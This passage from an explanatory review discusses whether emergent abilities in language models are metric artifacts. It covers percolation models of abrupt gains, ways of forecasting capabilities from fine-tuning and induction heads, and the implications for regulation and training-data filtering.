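Showing that they improve abruptly is a stronger objection, because the mirage explanation requires some smooth progress for the metric to distort. The drops in loss on separate tasks and the steps in Baherwani and colleagues' artificial task are evidence of abrupt improvement, though both occur within training runs. They make it less safe to assume that ability improves smoothly across model sizes, but they do not show that this assumption fails for the GPT-3 arithmetic results, where the smaller models had measurable ability.

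### What a metric has to measure

The last objection is that a smooth metric is useful only if it tracks progress on the task. Lubana and colleagues take the sum 10 + 11, whose answer is 21. One model answers 22 and another 11. The first answer is much closer, yet token edit distance treats them as equally wrong. (The paper states that each scores 1, whereas the formula it prints gives 0.5. Edit distance as Schaeffer and colleagues define it counts wrong tokens, so with one digit per token each does score 1. The tie stands in any case.)

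This shows that edit distance is a poor measure of numerical accuracy, but not that it made a real jump look gradual. To show that, the group would have needed to rescore the GPT-3 answers by numerical error and find a jump, which it did not do.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found, without relying on edit distance, that the small GPT-3 models scored above chance on the enlarged arithmetic test and that the LaMDA models' Brier scores changed smoothly with scale.

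Du and colleagues raise a version of the same objection to the Brier result. On four-option questions, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can look like steady progress when the model has only become less overconfident.

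Du and colleagues also reexamined the four LaMDA tasks in the mirage paper. They concluded that only the largest model beat uniform guessing, so the smooth curves would be consistent with an ability that appears late. This conclusion assumes that the published scores were divided by the number of options, which they infer from how low one of the scores was. Their enlarged arithmetic test is therefore the stronger of the two replies.

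Lubana and colleagues also tested their own network with the kind of metric they criticize. For the unscrambling task, they measured the share of tokens in the right place, which they regard as equivalent to edit distance. The jump that accompanies learning grammar was easy to see, but the later jump, which accompanies learning which words go together, was "only visible when zoomed." The group takes this as a sign that sudden improvements show up even under an unsuitable metric, although faintly. Schaeffer and colleagues could take the same curve as support for their own view, since the change looks dramatic under exact matching and negligible under partial credit. In the preprint, Lubana and colleagues had gone further and called the unscrambling results "not sensitive to metrics used." That is true of whether a change occurs, but the size of the change does depend on the metric.

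## Whether abrupt gains can be forecast

The two accounts imply different ways to forecast what the next model will be able to do. If the mirage claim is right, a forecaster should find a metric that registers small improvements, fit a smooth curve to the smaller models' scores and extend it. If a capability arrives through a phase transition, the curve before the transition gives little information about what follows, so the forecaster must work out what structure the network is learning and calculate how much data it needs to learn it. Lubana and colleagues tried this for the slow stage of training on their artificial language, in which the network learns which descriptions suit which entities.

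### The percolation model

Percolation theory describes how a large connected cluster forms in a network as links accumulate at random. To apply it, Lubana and colleagues treat the entities of a class as one set of points and the properties as another. They link an entity to a property when a training sentence pairs the two.

Suppose the training text has mentioned a woman eating, a student eating and a student jumping, but never a woman jumping. A chain of three links still connects "woman" to "jump," by way of "eat" and "student." The group assumes that the network can use such chains to infer that an unseen pair is valid. Links never cross between classes, so no chain connects a telephone to walking. In matrix form, let D have a row for each entity, a column for each property, and a 1 wherever training has shown the pair. Then

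T^(n) = (D Dᵀ)^n D

has a nonzero entry for every pair joined by a chain of at most 2n + 1 links. With n = 0 these are the pairs already seen, and n = 1 adds pairs like the jumping woman.

How far the chains reach depends on how many links there are. Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties, and p the probability that any given pair has a link. Someone who follows a link from an entity to a property will find that the property links to about p|E| other entities, each of which links to about p|K| other properties. Each round trip therefore multiplies the number of properties reached by about p²|E||K|. Below 1, the chains soon die out. Above 1, they keep branching and merge into one cluster that contains a sizable share of all the points. The threshold is where the product equals 1:

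p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|).

Since there are |E||K| possible pairs, this corresponds to about √(|E||K|) links. Lubana and colleagues derive the same result more rigorously from the distribution of links per point.

One class in the standard version of the language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is about 400 links, so the large cluster starts to form when the network has been trained on only about one pair in 400. Quadrupling the number of properties gives 648,000 pairs but only doubles the number of examples needed, because the threshold rises to about 800 links.

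This kind of percolation transition is continuous. Just above the threshold, the size of the large cluster is proportional to p − p_c, so its curve changes slope suddenly but does not jump. The share of pairs the network could infer should rise more gently at first, roughly as the square of p − p_c, because both the entity and the property must belong to the cluster.

The model assumes the network can follow chains of any length. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the match with percolation is exact only for an unlimited number of inference steps. Their main evidence that the network does something similar is how the transition moves when the language changes.

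### Testing the predicted shift

The group treats the number of training iterations as a measure of links added. With the number of entities fixed, the transition should then occur at an iteration proportional to √|K|. The researchers trained networks on languages with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties and plotted the scores against iterations divided by √|K|. If the prediction held, the bends in the curves would line up.

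They did line up, both for the share of correct descriptions and for the probability the network assigned to a valid description. An earlier rise in the same scores, which the group attributes to learning grammar, did not depend on the number of properties. The fit is approximate. For the probability measure, an exponent between 0.5 and 1 best matched the curves as a whole, but the group chose 0.5 because it aligned the transition points better.

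For unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions, the transition instead moved in proportion to |K|^1.5. Going from the smallest language tested to the largest delays the transition by a factor of 1.6 if the exponent is 0.5, and by a factor of 4.2 if it is 1.5. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the network needs extra time to learn the unscrambling procedure, but they do not explain the exponent. This is awkward for forecasting because unscrambling is the practical task, while the description score mainly measures whether the network has learned the underlying structure.

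The group predicted how the threshold would shift but not where it would be, and a rough calculation of its location comes out far too low. All ten classes together need about 4,000 links. Each iteration has 128 sentences, about a quarter of which describe an entity, so the network sees about 32 pairs per iteration and should reach the threshold after about 130 iterations. The actual transition came after on the order of 10,000 iterations.

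The simplest version of the model gets the scaling right but the position of the threshold badly wrong. Perhaps a pair counts as a link only after the network has seen it several times. In a separate estimate of what memorization could achieve, the group assumes at least four. That requirement would move the predicted threshold to roughly 7,000 iterations, much closer to the observed one. But it would make the scaling prediction worse, raising the exponent from 0.5 to about 0.85, because repeats become rarer as the number of pairs grows.

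The researchers could count entities and properties because they had designed the language, but nobody has a list of these for ordinary text. Lubana and colleagues propose looking for comparable regularities in open models such as Pythia. There appears to be no published test of the percolation account on a real language model, and no later forecasting study by Tanaka's group. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes the percolation account so that the points are regularities or concepts, the links show which of them can combine, and a capability appears once the learned regularities or concepts form a large connected component. To forecast with this version, someone would first have to identify those points and links in real data.

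### Forecasting from a better metric

The view that emergent abilities are an artifact of the metric has also run into difficulties. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Miranda, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) examined five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores tracked the computing power used to train them, at each step in the calculation of accuracy.

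The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of all the text it could produce. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a question-answering benchmark, the correlation between this value and computing power was above 0.75. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After that, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

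Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends partly on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has all the remaining 0.6, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the probability of each wrong option as well, and fluctuations in these probabilities do not cancel out when researchers average over many questions.

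The Brier score did not solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This weakens the practical lesson of the mirage paper, in which the Brier score had turned LaMDA's jumps into smooth curves. A smooth curve for existing models may not help predict how the next one will perform. The logarithm of the correct answer's probability is the most predictable quantity, but it is not enough to predict whether the model will choose that answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They leave open whether this is feasible, because the probability on wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the correct answer's probability is the same.

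Later work supports their caution. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concludes that most tasks have no predictable scaling law, and that a law found in one experimental setup may fail in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and adds that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. It also describes a finding that, as long as the training data stay the same, a model's overall loss corresponds to its capabilities even across different sizes and architectures. Loss is therefore a better guide than size, but a forecaster still has to find out the loss at which a new ability will appear.

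### Forecasting from early signs

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for that point using models that still performed at chance. Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training on examples of one task. They found that it made the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples moved the starting point further. They described the relationship with the formula

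E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the overall loss at which performance begins to rise, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, they could forecast the start of improvement from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed to reach it. On two other benchmarks, they needed about half. Larger models had already succeeded on all four. For APPS, a harder programming benchmark, they predicted that models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters. They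 could not check this forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

Snell and colleagues note that their fourfold lead is much smaller than the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported for abilities that smaller models already show. They also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the network, or it might bring out an ability that was already there, much as Park and colleagues' interventions did.

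Variation between training runs limits any forecast of a single threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes training 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then testing them on 40-digit numbers. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Some runs succeeded at sizes where most still failed, so a forecaster who trained many small models could spot an ability before it became typical. The forecaster would predict both the probability that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. However, training hundreds of copies of a very large model is too expensive for anyone to do.

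In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicts when an ability will appear within each training run. The study used 30 transformers with identical settings but different random starting points, and examined induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a component that attends to the previous token. The time this component formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training.

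This method is close to what Tanaka's group recommends, because it bases the forecast on a structure the ability requires. But Howe found that it can fail. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the component formed in all ten runs in which the experiment had blocked induction, so the method gave a false alarm each time. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method requires a known mechanism, and Howe tested it only on small models.

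It is also uncertain how far timing in small models carries over to large ones. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the components responsible for induction form at a point in training that does not depend on model size. But Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to continue repeated sequences earlier on average. The two results may be compatible, since the first concerns when a component forms and the second concerns when the model gives the right answer.

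### Consequences for testing, regulation and training data

Lubana and colleagues suggest that the tests they call for, which would detect shared regularities, could also give early warning of abrupt gains. After seeing several tasks improve together, researchers could build such a test and use it to anticipate the same improvement in later training runs. Because someone must first have seen the jump, the procedure is less useful for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown. In the artificial language, the tasks also improved soon after the network learned the relevant structure, so the warning would be short. Because the exponents differ (0.5 and 1.5), the warning should lengthen as the number of properties grows, but only if both rules continue to hold.

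The group connects this work to regulation. It argues that risk-based rules, such as the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, assume that people can work out a system's capabilities in advance. Existing methods can only forecast results on familiar benchmarks for models trained with a few times more computing power, or give a warning during training when researchers already understand the mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers disagree about how unpredictable capability leaps are and cannot yet determine whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

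Hidden capabilities are a separate problem for regulators, because a model that fails a benchmark may still have the ability being tested. The same international report gives the example of language models, which became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Evaluators who want to rule out an ability therefore need to vary the prompts and try fine-tuning. Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, since the model may have learned the ability from the new examples.

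Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training images of one combination from 0 to 300 and found that their image generator needed a minimum number before it began to learn the corresponding concept. About 10 images of large blue circles were enough for it to learn color rapidly, but it learned shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. Developers often try to prevent a model from producing harmful images by removing examples from the training data, but in a large dataset a few will almost certainly remain. The group suggests that imperfect filtering may be enough if the number left is below the threshold.

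The color result is not very reassuring. In a training set of 5,000 images, 10 examples are only 0.2%, and the gap between color and shape means a developer could not assume the same limit for every concept. Okawa and colleagues also found that rare concepts take more training to learn, so an example count that is safe for a short run may be too high for a longer one. And they tested the generator with ordinary prompts, but the group's next paper showed that such prompts can miss an ability the network already has.
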